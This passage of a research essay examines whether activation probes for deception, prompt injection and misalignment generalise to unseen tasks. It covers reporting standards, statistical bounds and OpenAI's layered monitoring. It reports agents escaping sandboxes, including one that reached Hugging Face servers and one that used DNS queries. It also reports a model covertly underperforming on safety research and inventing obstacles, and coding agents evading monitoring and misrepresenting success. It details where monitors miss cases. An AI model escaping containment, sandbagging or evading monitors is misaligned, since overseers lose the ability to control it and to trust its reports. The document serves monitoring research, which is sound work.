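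Developers would not know in advance which kind of deception a monitor will encounter. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that they decide which kinds worry them most, or combine several probes. Combining probes adds false alarms. If 16 probes each had an independent 1% false-positive rate and any one of them could raise the alarm, together they would flag about 15% of harmless cases. The real rate would be lower because many of the 16 probes give similar scores, but that similarity also means they are less specialised than their names suggest.

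### Persona-based training

Mahadik and Skapars tried to remove shortcuts by giving the probe much less information. They asked two small Llama models to answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character, then used principal component analysis to find the three directions along which the characters differed most. They reduced each training transcript to its positions along these directions and trained an ordinary logistic regression on those three numbers.

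A probe with only three inputs can use a shortcut only if the shortcut affects at least one of them. The directions also come from many characters answering the same questions, so they are less likely to reflect the quirks of any one deception dataset. The method requires no labels from the target task.

Across five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, the method improved most transfers from one dataset to another. The gains were largest where ordinary probes had done badly, but some scores on held-out data from the training task fell. Directions from a combined set of deceptive and sycophantic characters also improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy.

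Individual gains are uncertain because six of the ten test sets have 40 examples or fewer. With 20 positives and 20 negatives, a probe that guesses at random would often score between 0.32 and 0.68. The characters also come from instructions, so the three directions may partly represent being told to play a disreputable role. Mahadik and Skapars found that adding characters did not steadily improve the results, so developers have no simple rule for choosing them.

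### A few labelled examples from the target task

A developer who can label some target examples can add them to the training data, and the two-feature example shows why even a few might help. The probe with weight 1 on deception and 3 on the cue gives a deceptive source transcript a score of 4, or a probability of 98.2%. If the cue is reversed in the target task, the probe gives a deceptive transcript a score of −2, or a probability of 11.9%.

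Logistic regression adjusts its weights in proportion to these errors in probability, which are 0.018 for a source transcript and 0.881 for a target transcript. One target transcript therefore lowers the cue's weight as much as 49 source transcripts raise it. Real activations have thousands of entries, so the probe might instead fit a few new examples using a feature they share by chance.

Labels can also help a developer choose between existing probes, but small samples can identify only large differences. If a probe's true AUROC is 0.70, an estimate from 25 positives and 25 negatives has a standard error of about 0.07, so 50 labels would often fail to distinguish it from a probe that scores 0.75. Natarajan and colleagues used 50 examples from each of three datasets to choose their single probe, which gained only 0.032 on average.

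Full training on the target task does far better. When the same team trained probes on 80% of each target dataset, the AUROC on the rest was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. These results don't show how many labels a developer would need to get most of that benefit. Some of the near-perfect scores may come from shortcuts in the target datasets, since the training and test examples shared a source. Using any target labels also means that the task is no longer unseen, as with flipping a reversed probe.

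### Whether more varied data helps

The FIBS results appear to conflict with those of Hopkins and colleagues in Anthropic's fellowship programme, whose detectors improved little on new kinds of lie when trained on a wider mix of data. The studies differ in almost every important respect:

| | Hollinsworth and colleagues | Hopkins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Probes on the monitored model's activations | Language models fine-tuned to judge transcripts |
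| Models | Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3, up to hundreds of billions of parameters or more | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters |
| Data | 163,016 transcripts in 28 families | About 200,000 examples from 12 settings, with half the lie types used for training |
| Source of lies | Mostly inserted replies | Models' own answers |
| Labels | Statements the model believes to be false | Also omissions and misleading statements |
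| Main test | Hidden side tasks by agents | Kinds of lie left out of training |
| AUROC on the main test | Up to 0.987 | 0.70–0.75 |

Hollinsworth and colleagues' own experiments narrow the disagreement. When they enlarged the training set, every version contained all 28 families, so the gains don't show that variety helps. To test variety separately, they held the number of transcripts fixed and changed the number of families, training 640 probes on Qwen3.5-397B.

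Adding families gave a clear improvement in only 16 of 108 comparisons. Fifteen of these used 6,000 transcripts, and nine of the fifteen were improvements of 0.016 to 0.049 over a single family. With 39,000 transcripts, going from 14 families to all 28 changed the mean AUROC by at most 0.005. Both studies found that more variety did little by itself, though the first study did not test fewer than 14 families with 39,000 transcripts. Most FIBS families share the follow-up format, so adding families changes the topic more than the judgement the probe has to make.

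The amount of data is unlikely to explain the difference in scores, since both datasets are large. Model size alone can't explain it either. The EFC probe caught 74.7% of the positive steps in SHADE-Arena at a 1% false-positive rate on Qwen3.5-27B, which is about the same size as the largest Gemma 3 model. This was slightly more than it caught on Qwen3.5-397B. However, Qwen3.5 is a newer family and may represent falsehoods more clearly than Gemma 3.

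The labels and tests are a more likely explanation. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a follow-up question after every step, which made each agent test similar to the training task of judging whether a short reply contradicts the conversation. The evidence was also visible in the actions, since a language model that read only those reached 0.977. Hopkins and colleagues' detectors, by contrast, had to recognise new kinds of lie, some of which depended on beliefs that the transcript did not reveal.

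No experiment in either study separates these explanations. A direct test would be to train both kinds of detector on both datasets, using the same model, and score all four detectors on the same unseen kinds of lie. If FIBS improved both kinds of detector, the training data would be the likely cause. If probes did better whichever dataset they were trained on, the advantage would come from reading activations.

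## How to design and report a test on unseen tasks

To measure how well a probe works on unseen tasks, researchers have to hold out whole tasks, not a random share of the transcripts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 with random splits, but 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and pooled the predictions on the held-out datasets. In pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt, the share ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models, the AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

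In leave-one-task-out testing, a researcher with K tasks trains K probes, each on K − 1 tasks, and scores each probe only on the task missing from its training data. For a transfer matrix, the researcher instead trains each probe on a single task, to see which tasks help with which others. Leave-one-task-out testing is closer to practice, where a developer would train on everything available.

Holding out whole tasks can also change which method looks best. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) compares probes on seven safety benchmarks. Probes with optimised weights did better than a simpler method based on class averages when all seven benchmarks were in the training data. When each benchmark was left out of training in turn, both methods had an AUROC of 0.889.

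### The procedure

1. Define what counts as one task, and write down what score counts as a pass.
2. Keep all of a task's transcripts on the same side of the split, and remove copies of them from the other tasks.
3. Fix the layer, sign, threshold and any prompt using source tasks only.
4. Train a probe on each task and score it on every other task. Then run the leave-one-task-out test.
5. Report every score, and name any task that the analysis dropped.

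The first step is hard because two datasets can belong to the same task. Fomin merged two datasets of password-extraction attempts because both used the same system prompt. Otherwise, holding out one would have left very similar examples in the training data.

Unrelated datasets can share examples too. Fomin's audit found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in another dataset. Holding out a dataset does not eliminate this leak, as the paper claims it does, because the copies in the other datasets remain in training. The scores on harmless prompts may therefore be slightly too high.

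A task should also contain both positives and negatives. Eleven of Fomin's 17 merged datasets contained only one or the other, which makes it impossible to calculate their AUROC and hard to interpret their accuracy. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) ran the same kind of test with 29 datasets. A linear probe caught all 1,020 attacks in InjecAgent, where malicious instructions arrive in the results of an agent's tools. InjecAgent has no harmless conversations in the same format, so this score doesn't show whether the probe recognised the attacks or the format. The probe also flagged 99.6% of the harmless tool-use conversations in a held-out dataset, so it may have recognised the format.

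### How choices made on target data leak information

Labels from the target task can influence a probe's test result even when the probe's training data excludes that task. This happens whenever a researcher tries several versions of the probe on the target task and keeps the best one.

Fomin published accuracies for seven combinations of layer and token position, so we can calculate how much this inflates a score. The table compares three ways of choosing a combination, using the unweighted mean over the 17 datasets.

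| Choice of layer and token position | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fomin's default for every dataset (last layer, last token of the user's message) | 80.6% |
| For each dataset, the combination with the best mean on the other 16 | 78.2% |
| For each dataset, the combination with the best score on that dataset | 85.8% |

Only the last row's choice is based on the target's labels, and its score is 7.6 points higher than that of the row above. Most of the datasets have at least 1,000 prompts, so little of this gain is due to luck. Different layers suit different datasets, but a developer with an unlabelled task can't tell which layer suits it. On LLMail, a set of malicious emails, the best combination catches 84.0% of the attacks, while the one chosen using the other 16 datasets catches only 29.1%.

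The middle row still has a small leak, because the probes scored on the other 16 datasets were trained partly on the held-out dataset. A nested test avoids this. With ten tasks, the researcher sets task 10 aside and runs a leave-one-task-out test among the first nine for each candidate layer. They then train a probe on all nine at the best layer, score it once on task 10, and repeat the procedure with each of the other tasks set aside in turn.

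Choosing a probe's threshold using held-out data also leaks information about the new task into the test. In Fomin's test, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. David and colleagues measured accuracy with the threshold fixed at 0.5 for every dataset. They argue that tuning it on each held-out dataset would test the probe together with a recalibration step that needs data from the new task.

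The instruction given to the model is another choice to fix before testing. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that asking the model to classify its input makes malicious and harmless prompts easier to separate across datasets, even when the labels it chooses between are meaningless. A researcher who tried ten instructions and kept the one that scored best on the held-out task would be fitting the instruction to that task.

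Using the target task to choose a probe's sign is also a leak, as with the reversed probes. Revising the method after seeing the target's results means the task is no longer unseen. It can still serve for development, but the final score has to come from another task.

### Why the number of tasks matters more than the number of transcripts

Suppose a probe's true AUROC varies between tasks with a standard deviation of τ, and that estimating it from m transcripts adds an error with a standard deviation of σ/√m. The mean over n tasks then has a standard error of

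√( τ²/n + σ²/(nm) )

Collecting more transcripts per task reduces only the second term. If τ is 0.15 and the error within each task is 0.03, which is typical of a few hundred transcripts, the standard error with three tasks is 0.088. Ten times as many transcripts per task would lower it only to 0.087, while ten times as many tasks would lower it to 0.028.

David and colleagues had seven datasets with both malicious and harmless prompts. When they held out each in turn, the linear probe's mean AUROC was 0.814, with a standard deviation of 0.164. Across random splits of the full collection, the standard deviation was 0.0001. Treating the seven datasets as a random sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.97 for the mean.

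Fomin's published interval for the AUROC of 0.912 is far narrower, from 0.911 to 0.915, because Fomin treats each of 105,034 prompts as an independent observation. The interval shows how much the AUROC might vary with new prompts from the same datasets. The AUROC for individual held-out datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the interval is almost no help in predicting the AUROC on a new dataset.

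A developer usually cares more about the next task than about the mean. Let q be the share of all possible tasks on which the probe would fail. The probability that it passes on n randomly chosen tasks is (1 − q)ⁿ. If it does pass on all of them, the 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this probability 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Held-out tasks, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate for a further task |
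|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Gao's rule for certifying alarm thresholds uses the same reasoning, but it counts each harmless agent run as one observation, whereas here each type of task counts as one. Even if Kumar's probes had transferred perfectly among three kinds of deception, the failure rate on a fourth kind could have been as high as 63%. With ten tasks, a single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 26% to 39%.

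The number of transcripts doesn't appear in the formula. A researcher needs enough transcripts to tell whether the probe passed on each task, but adding more doesn't tighten the bound.

The bound assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population and that the next task will come from it too. Collections of benchmarks usually break this assumption because researchers reuse one another's prompts and templates and favour behaviour that is easy to elicit and label.

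Two related datasets give less information than two independent tasks. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of harmful requests, and their activations are similar. When Fomin held them out one at a time, the probes caught 71.1% of the requests, compared with 44.6% when both were held out together. If 28 datasets really belonged to five families, it would be safer to set n to 5, which raises the bound from 10% to 45%.

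Bounds of this kind don't apply to attackers, who choose the next task because they expect the probe to fail on it. Fomin similarly points out that leave-one-out testing doesn't measure robustness to adaptive attacks.

### A stricter split for prompt injection

Holding out one dataset at a time may still leave the same attack or system prompt in the training data. Dong, Liu and colleagues used a stricter split in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026). They trained linear probes on eight open models to detect whether the latest tool result contained a planted instruction, using data from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks.

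Each of their 92 settings combines a suite of user tasks, an attack template and a system prompt. They trained on eight settings and reserved 16, called "held-out strict", in which none of the three components appears in training.

| Component | Training settings | Held-out strict settings |
|---|---|---|
| Suites | Slack messaging, office work | Banking, travel |
| Attacks | A plain to-do note, a long "important message" | Four other templates |
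| System prompts | Default, balanced safety reminder | Careful tool use, explicit safety reminder |

At each model's best layer, the AUROC on the strict set was between about 0.93 and 0.98. On Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on 256 examples reached 0.909, and one trained on all 32,165 reached 0.976. With small training sets, the training score rose quickly while the strict score lagged, but the gap narrowed as the training set grew.

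Dong and colleagues take the narrowing as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts specific to the training data. That is plausible, but a shortcut that works in both the training and strict settings would not show up in the gap. Two of the four "unseen" attacks reuse the text of the long "important message", one without its opening lines and the other with added instructions for calling tools. All 92 settings also come from the same benchmark, so a test on other benchmarks is useful additional evidence. The Qwen3-8B probe reached 0.965 on a mixture of two others.

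The strict scores are also somewhat inflated, because the team picked each model's layer by its AUROC on the strict set itself. This probably mattered little for Qwen3-8B, which averaged 0.948 over all layers. It could matter a lot for Qwen3.5-9B, since probes reading the end of the prompt in a comparison of token positions averaged 0.718 over all layers of that model but reached 0.926 at the best one. Dong and colleagues describe their figures as the strongest signal in each model, and they advise developers to choose the layer on separate calibration data.

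The strict set contains tens of thousands of examples for most of the models but few independent tasks, since its 16 settings come from only two suites. If a probe passed on all 16 settings, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 17% assuming the settings were independent, but 78% for a new suite. The headline result is a single AUROC over all 16 settings, which could hide a failure on one of them.

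### What an honest report contains

A reader needs the following information to judge how far a result extends:

- the tasks in training and in testing, with the number of positives and negatives in each
- the score for every task, with an interval, and the variation between tasks
- the worst task, by name
- recall at a threshold fixed beforehand, and the false-positive rate that the threshold actually produced
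- a text-only baseline and a prompted baseline, tested on the same held-out tasks
- the labelling rule and an estimate of its error rate
- the exact version of the monitored model
- every preset standard, including any that the probe missed
- the tasks that nobody tested

Recall belongs in the report because a probe with a tolerable AUROC can still detect very poorly. For David and colleagues' linear probe, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 97.4% with random splits. On the seven held-out datasets that contained both classes, it averaged 38.9% and ranged from 0.5% to 93.5%. The held-out figures are generous because the team reset the threshold on each dataset.

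*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that the words alone reveal the label in many public safety datasets, so probes approach a perfect score after very few examples. A test on unseen tasks should therefore include a text-only baseline, trained and tested on the same tasks as the probe. If the baseline transfers equally well, the result gives no reason to prefer a probe.

The report should give the wording of the prompted baseline, and preferably results for several wordings. Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge prompts using four different wordings. It caught between 11% and 93% of the planted instructions, with false-positive rates between 0.5% and 18.9%. A researcher could therefore make the probe look better or worse by choosing which wording to compare it with. At a false-positive rate of about 3.5%, Llama caught 46.0% with the best comparable wording, and the probe caught 68.2%.

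The model version matters because results for one model may not hold for another. Fomin's probes caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B.

General reporting standards cover part of this list. Model cards, a format for documenting trained models that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are meant to include intended and out-of-scope uses, evaluation data, decision thresholds and separate results for relevant groups and conditions. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, uses its paper checklist to ask authors to make claims that reflect how far their results can be expected to generalise and to state which source of variation their error bars capture. Neither standard requires a test on whole held-out tasks, so developers could meet both by testing a probe only on a random split, as long as they said so.

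### A specimen report

The August 2026 replication on Apollo Research's transcripts contains enough detail to fill in most of such a report.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Deceptive versus honest responses |
| Tasks, each used as source and target | Role play (84 honest, 203 deceptive), insider trading (80 honest, 91 deceptive), sandbagging (512 honest, 420 deceptive) |
| Monitored models | Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, all instruction-tuned |
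| Source of the text | Llama-3.3-70B, so all responses are off-policy |
| Probe | Logistic regression on activations averaged over the response |
| Fixed beforehand | Layer at 27.5% of model depth, as in the original study; same scoring rule for every test |
| Preset minimum | Same-task AUROC of 0.94 for role play on Llama-3.1-8B. **Missed, at 0.9365.** The author continued with the transfer tests |
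| Change of method | Five-fold cross-validation replaced a single split, which had given 0.88 to 0.97, before the transfer tests |
| Same-task AUROC | Mean between 0.88 and 0.91 |
| Cross-task AUROC | Mean 0.468 over 30 tests, 11 of them below 0.5 |
| Worst pair | Role play to sandbagging: 0.157 on Llama-3.1-8B (95% interval about 0.13 to 0.19) and 0.273 on the best of the five models |
| Recall at a fixed threshold | Not reported |
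| Text-only and prompted baselines | Not reported |
| Labels | Apollo Research's grades for the 70B model's responses; error rate not reported |
| Not tested | New probes on the 70B model, responses written by the small models, other kinds of deception |

A full version would include all 30 cross-task scores with their intervals. The most useful missing entry is the text-only baseline, which could show whether the wording of the answers alone was enough to produce the near-perfect same-task scores on sandbagging.

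The missed minimum belongs in the table even though the shortfall was only 0.0035. A preset standard is useful only if readers can see when a researcher has set it aside. The replication reports both the miss and the change of method.

### Turning broad claims into supported ones

A claim should name the tasks, the models and the measure behind it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, for example, reports that its probes classified every prompt from two collections of harmful requests as ordinary use, and warns against treating evaluation-awareness probes as general-purpose safety monitors.

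The first claim in the table below is close to Fomin's own wording, and the second condenses claims by Dong and colleagues. A reader might draw the third from the replication, although its author rejects that conclusion.

| Broad claim | Claim that the data support |
|---|---|
| The probe's true AUROC on new data is 0.912. | On Llama-3.1-8B, with each of 17 datasets left out in turn, the AUROC over all predictions was 0.912. Accuracy on single datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%. |
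| Probes detect prompt injection in unseen settings and withstand adaptive attacks. | On 16 AgentDojo settings with new suites, attack templates and system prompts, probes for eight models had AUROCs of about 0.93 to 0.98, at layers chosen on those settings. The adaptive attacks did not directly optimise against the probe. |
| Deception probes don't generalise. | On five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on one of three datasets had a mean AUROC of 0.468 on the other two. A larger model had written all the text. |

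## What evidence would justify using a probe outside its tested tasks

A developer who wants to run a probe on new tasks usually knows its error rate on the source task and has plenty of unlabelled text from the new ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what this information can guarantee. Their bound holds for every classifier in a given class, such as all linear probes with a threshold:

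target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The two errors are the shares of source and target examples that the probe misclassifies. The divergence, d, measures how differently the inputs of the two tasks are distributed. Two probes may disagree more often on one task's inputs than on the other's, and ½d is the largest such gap for any pair of probes. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single probe could achieve.

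The proof compares the trained probe with the joint probe, which achieves this lowest sum. The trained probe misclassifies a target example only if the joint probe is wrong about it or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on target inputs exceeds their rate on source inputs by at most ½d, and on source inputs they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding the joint probe's target error rate, ½d and both probes' source error rates gives the bound.

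Shortcuts make ½d large. In the two-feature example with the cue reversed, a probe that uses only the deception feature is right on both tasks, so λ is 0. But a probe for deception and a probe for the cue agree on every source example and disagree on every target example, so ½d is 1. The bound on target error is then 100%, and the probe with weights 1 and 3 reaches it by getting every target example wrong. If the two tasks define or represent deception in conflicting ways, λ is large instead.

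A developer can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier misclassifies only 5% of new examples from each task, ½d is at least 0.9 and the guarantee is nearly useless. Divergences this large will be common, because a linear classifier can easily tell casual chat from medical notes. But a large divergence doesn't mean the probe will fail. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes for high-stakes conversations on text written by GPT-4o, and the probes transferred well to medical notes.

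Estimating d from a finite sample adds another term to the bound. For a linear probe on the largest Gemma 3 model, this term is about 4.6 with 100,000 unlabelled transcripts from each task, at 95% confidence. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound that large is uninformative. With 100 million transcripts from each task, the term is still 0.18. The bound is therefore impractical for certifying a probe, but it does show what evidence the developer lacks.

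### Two tasks that only labels can tell apart

Suppose a model plays a dishonest character, and half of its replies are false. In task A, the false replies count as lies. In task B, the true ones do, because the user expects a falsehood, as in the expectation-inverted data of Ying and colleagues. A probe trained on ordinary statements flags 98% of the false replies and 2% of the true ones.

| | Task A | Task B |
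|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Half the divergence (assumed) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Best joint error, λ | at most 0.04 | at least 0.86 |
| Actual target error | 0.02 | 0.98 |

For task A, λ is at most 0.04 because the probe has an error of 0.02 on each task. For task B, λ must be at least 0.86, or the bound would be lower than the actual error.

The two tasks have identical replies and differ only in their labels, so collecting more replies or studying their activations can't show which task the developer has.

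Writing down the labelling rule would resolve this example, but we still wouldn't know λ in general, because the model may represent the same property differently in the new task, and λ includes an error on target examples that nobody has labelled. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small. A developer needs evidence for that assumption to justify relying on a probe.

### Held-out tasks and predictions made in advance

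The most direct evidence comes from labelled tasks sampled from the intended use. A developer could list the settings in which the probe will run, such as customer support, code review and long research sessions, draw some at random and label examples from each. If the probe passed on 29 independent tasks, the earlier bound would limit its failure rate on further tasks of those kinds to just under 10%. Public benchmarks don't support this inference, because they aren't a random sample of the developer's traffic.

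Even on a well-chosen task, a model can behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being evaluated. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for comparing them. A probe's test score, however, may partly reflect the model's awareness of being tested, which would be missing from ordinary traffic.

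Testing a probe on a sample of tasks supports claims only about the population those tasks were drawn from. To justify using it outside that population, a developer has to know why the probe works on some tasks and fails on others, and the best way to show this is to predict transfer before measuring it. The predictions need to include failures. If a probe passes eight of ten new tasks, someone who predicts a pass every time gets eight right without understanding why the probe works. Naming the two failures beforehand would be much stronger evidence of understanding, since a random guess at which two would fail has only a 1 in 45 chance of being right.

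Deception research has few predictions of this kind. Kumar derived one from the single-direction hypothesis, and it failed. Ying and colleagues' covariance-weighted similarity can't make such predictions because it requires labels from the target task. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lies did, which gives other researchers a rule to test on new tasks. Even a rule that has predicted transfer well could fail on a task unlike those it was tested on.

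### Causal tests

A causal test changes a model's activations along some direction and checks whether its behaviour changes. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes models that gave harmful replies to unrelated prompts after being fine-tuned on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as car maintenance. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into interpretable directions, to look for directions that had become more active. Pushing GPT-4o's activations along one of these increased the misbehaviour, and pushing them the other way reduced it.

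This is a reason to expect that a monitor reading that direction would detect similar misbehaviour in new areas. But misbehaviour with a different cause, such as a model hiding a mistake to finish its task, might not involve that direction.

A direction that controls behaviour can also be a poor detector, as Luikham's study of deception showed. A good probe can also fail a causal test, because the weights that best detect a property may not match the way the property changes the activations. Suppose honest and deceptive activations differ only in their first entry, and random variation in the first two entries has a correlation of 0.9. The best probe then has weights proportional to (1, −0.9). It uses the second entry to cancel noise in the first, although the second entry has the same average in both groups. Adding the weight vector to the activations would change the second entry almost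 as much as the first, whereas deception changes only the first. Researchers should therefore run causal tests on the average difference between the groups as well as on the probe's weights.

High scores don't show that a monitor detects the computation behind the behaviour. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict, for example, whether a hint from the user had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the original conversation, while others used activations from the same model processing an altered copy.

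| Activations available to the monitor | AUROC, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same text, reformatted as a single message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same conversation with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Paraphrased conversation | 0.87–0.91 |

The original activations gave an advantage of at most 0.014 over the best alternative, so most of the information these monitors used was available without those activations. The altered copies still included the model's answer, and the same model processed them, so processing them probably repeated much of the original computation. The original activations helped more where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour. Oldfield and colleagues used small trainable additions to the model, which are more flexible than linear probes, so the size of the advantage may differ for a linear probe.

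### OpenAI's monitoring layers

OpenAI uses probes in a role that requires less proof than most. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a system for monitoring its own models in four layers:

- **Layer 0:** activation probes
- **Layer 1:** a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools
- **Layer 2:** an investigating agent that can read the full history and run code
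- **Layer 3:** an automated investigation that compares the transcript with network logs and other records in sensitive cases

According to a news report on the post, Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company tunes the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even if this causes false alarms. The company is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the layer 1 reviewer.

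NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026) reports that traffic from reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models, and from internal use of the coding tool Codex, bypasses the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. In those settings, a probe failure can't keep a case from reaching the reviewer.

OpenAI also replayed a recorded incident. In July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment and ran code on servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the current monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that no one has published an independent validation of this result.

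A replay shows that a monitor would have caught a real failure, which has detail that invented examples lack. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after this incident, so it was not an unseen task. Under the bound for held-out tasks, even if the monitor caught one truly unseen incident, its failure rate on the next kind of incident could still be as high as 95%. The alert time is also for the whole system, and the reviewer might have raised the same alarm without the probes. To test the probes, OpenAI would have to report which steps the probes flagged on their own.

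In September, the company's monitors also took less than 15 minutes to catch a new incident, in which a model in a training run escaped an isolated environment using DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses. A person began reviewing it three minutes after it was detected. This is better evidence than a replay because nobody knew about the incident in advance. But if that run already bypassed the probes, the detection is evidence about the reviewer rather than the probes.

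Recorded incidents are less useful once the model changes. If a new model reads a transcript that an older one wrote, the text is off-policy, and the new model's activations may not resemble those it would have when misbehaving itself. Frozen probes can also stop working after the model is fine-tuned. A developer therefore has to repeat the tests on each new version, using examples of that version's own misbehaviour where possible. OpenAI warns that evidence from one generation of models may not be enough for the next. It uses auditing agents to provoke misbehaviour in its models and check whether the safeguards still detect it, and these audits could supply new examples.

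### Estimating missed cases from a random sample

Without a random sample like OpenAI's, a developer would learn only about the cases the probe flags and could not estimate recall. If the sample contains 5% of unflagged traffic, each missed case has a 1 in 20 chance of being in it, so each one found represents about 20 missed cases.

Suppose the probe screens a million transcripts and flags 100,000. The reviewer finds 60 true cases among the flagged transcripts, and also reads 45,000 of the 900,000 unflagged ones and finds two more.

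estimated missed cases = 2 / 0.05 = 40

estimated recall = 60 / (60 + 40) = 60%

The 60% recall estimate is based on a count of only two. The 95% interval for the number of missed cases runs from 6 to 141, so recall could be anywhere from about 30% to 91%. With ten times as much traffic and ten times as many cases found, the estimate would still be 60%, but the interval for recall would narrow to roughly 50% to 71%.

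A sample with no missed cases is weak evidence too. If the probe had missed 5 cases, the chance of finding none of them would be 0.95⁵, or 77%. If it had missed 40, the chance would still be 13%. Finding none is consistent with up to 58 missed cases at the 95% confidence level.

Common misbehaviour is much easier to measure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them, and of misrepresenting success in a similar share. If a probe missed all the cases of one kind, a 5% sample of those sessions would contain about nine missed cases. When only one transcript in 10,000 is a true case, as in the earlier example, a developer may need months of traffic to find that many, and the model may change in the meantime.

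Sampling works better for long incidents than for isolated ones. If agents produce 100 unflagged transcripts during one incident, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 99.4%. If a harmful action appears in only one transcript, the chance that the sample includes it is 5%.

The developer can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed cases are likely to be. A reviewed case that had a 50% chance of selection then counts as two, and one that had a 1% chance counts as 100. The sample still has to include some of the lowest-scoring cases, because a probe that ranks cases from a new task backwards gives the true cases the lowest scores.

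The estimated number of missed cases depends on the reviewer's accuracy. If the reviewer recognises only half the cases it reads, the developer will find only half of the missed cases in the sample and underestimate the total. False alarms inflate the estimate. A reviewer that wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts would raise about 450 false alarms in the sample, and each one that further checks did not catch would add 20 to the estimate.

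A reviewer may miss some misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In a coding evaluation, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when OpenAI presented the tasks as safety research, and about 16% when it presented matched tasks as capabilities work. Researchers found the problem before the monitors detected it, and in most of the original sessions the monitors never flagged it as misalignment. A larger random sample would not have helped if the same reviewer had read it.

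### How much proof each role requires

Using a probe to choose which transcripts a stronger reviewer reads requires less evidence than using it to decide whether a model is safe to release.

| Role | Costly error | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First filter before a stronger reviewer | Missed cases, which never reach the reviewer | Recall estimated from a random sample of unflagged traffic |
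| Sole alarm | Missed cases, and so many false alarms that staff stop checking | Recall and false-positive rate on many held-out tasks from the intended use |
| Automatic block | False positives, which stop legitimate work | False-positive rate on each kind of live traffic |
| Evidence that a model is safe | Missed cases, which make a dangerous model look safe | Recall on the feared behaviour in the exact model version, with successful advance predictions and causal tests |

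False alarms can be acceptable when a probe is used as a first filter, because the reviewer corrects them. The probe in the example above flagged 10% of all traffic. If it blocked those requests automatically, it would stop nearly 100,000 harmless requests in every million.

The false-positive rate is the easiest number to measure because harmless traffic is plentiful, but a low overall rate can hide serious harm to one group of users. Suppose security work makes up 1% of harmless traffic. If the probe blocks half of that work and 0.5% of everything else, the overall rate is still only about 1%. Using a probe to block requests automatically therefore requires a separate false-positive rate for each kind of work it might disrupt. It also requires a quick way for users to challenge a block.

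When a probe is the only alarm, staff investigate what it flags. Unless someone also reviews unflagged traffic, they can't tell a fall in the probe's recall from an improvement in the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside model alignment, isolated environments and safeguards that block actions. These other measures may limit the damage when a monitor fails.

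The hardest use of a probe to justify is treating the absence of flags as evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the probe does not flag the model in a test designed to reveal that aim. The probe has a 1% chance of flagging a model without the aim.

| Chance that the probe flags a model with the aim | Probability of a hidden aim after a silent test |
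|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 10% |

If a probe can't detect the kind of aim a developer is worried about, the lack of an alert is no evidence that the model lacks that aim. The developer can't determine from the probe's score on its source task whether it can detect the aim, and labelled examples of the feared behaviour may not exist. The evidence discussed so far also doesn't cover models that deliberately evade their monitors, which require separate tests.

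### Whether to deploy an imperfect probe

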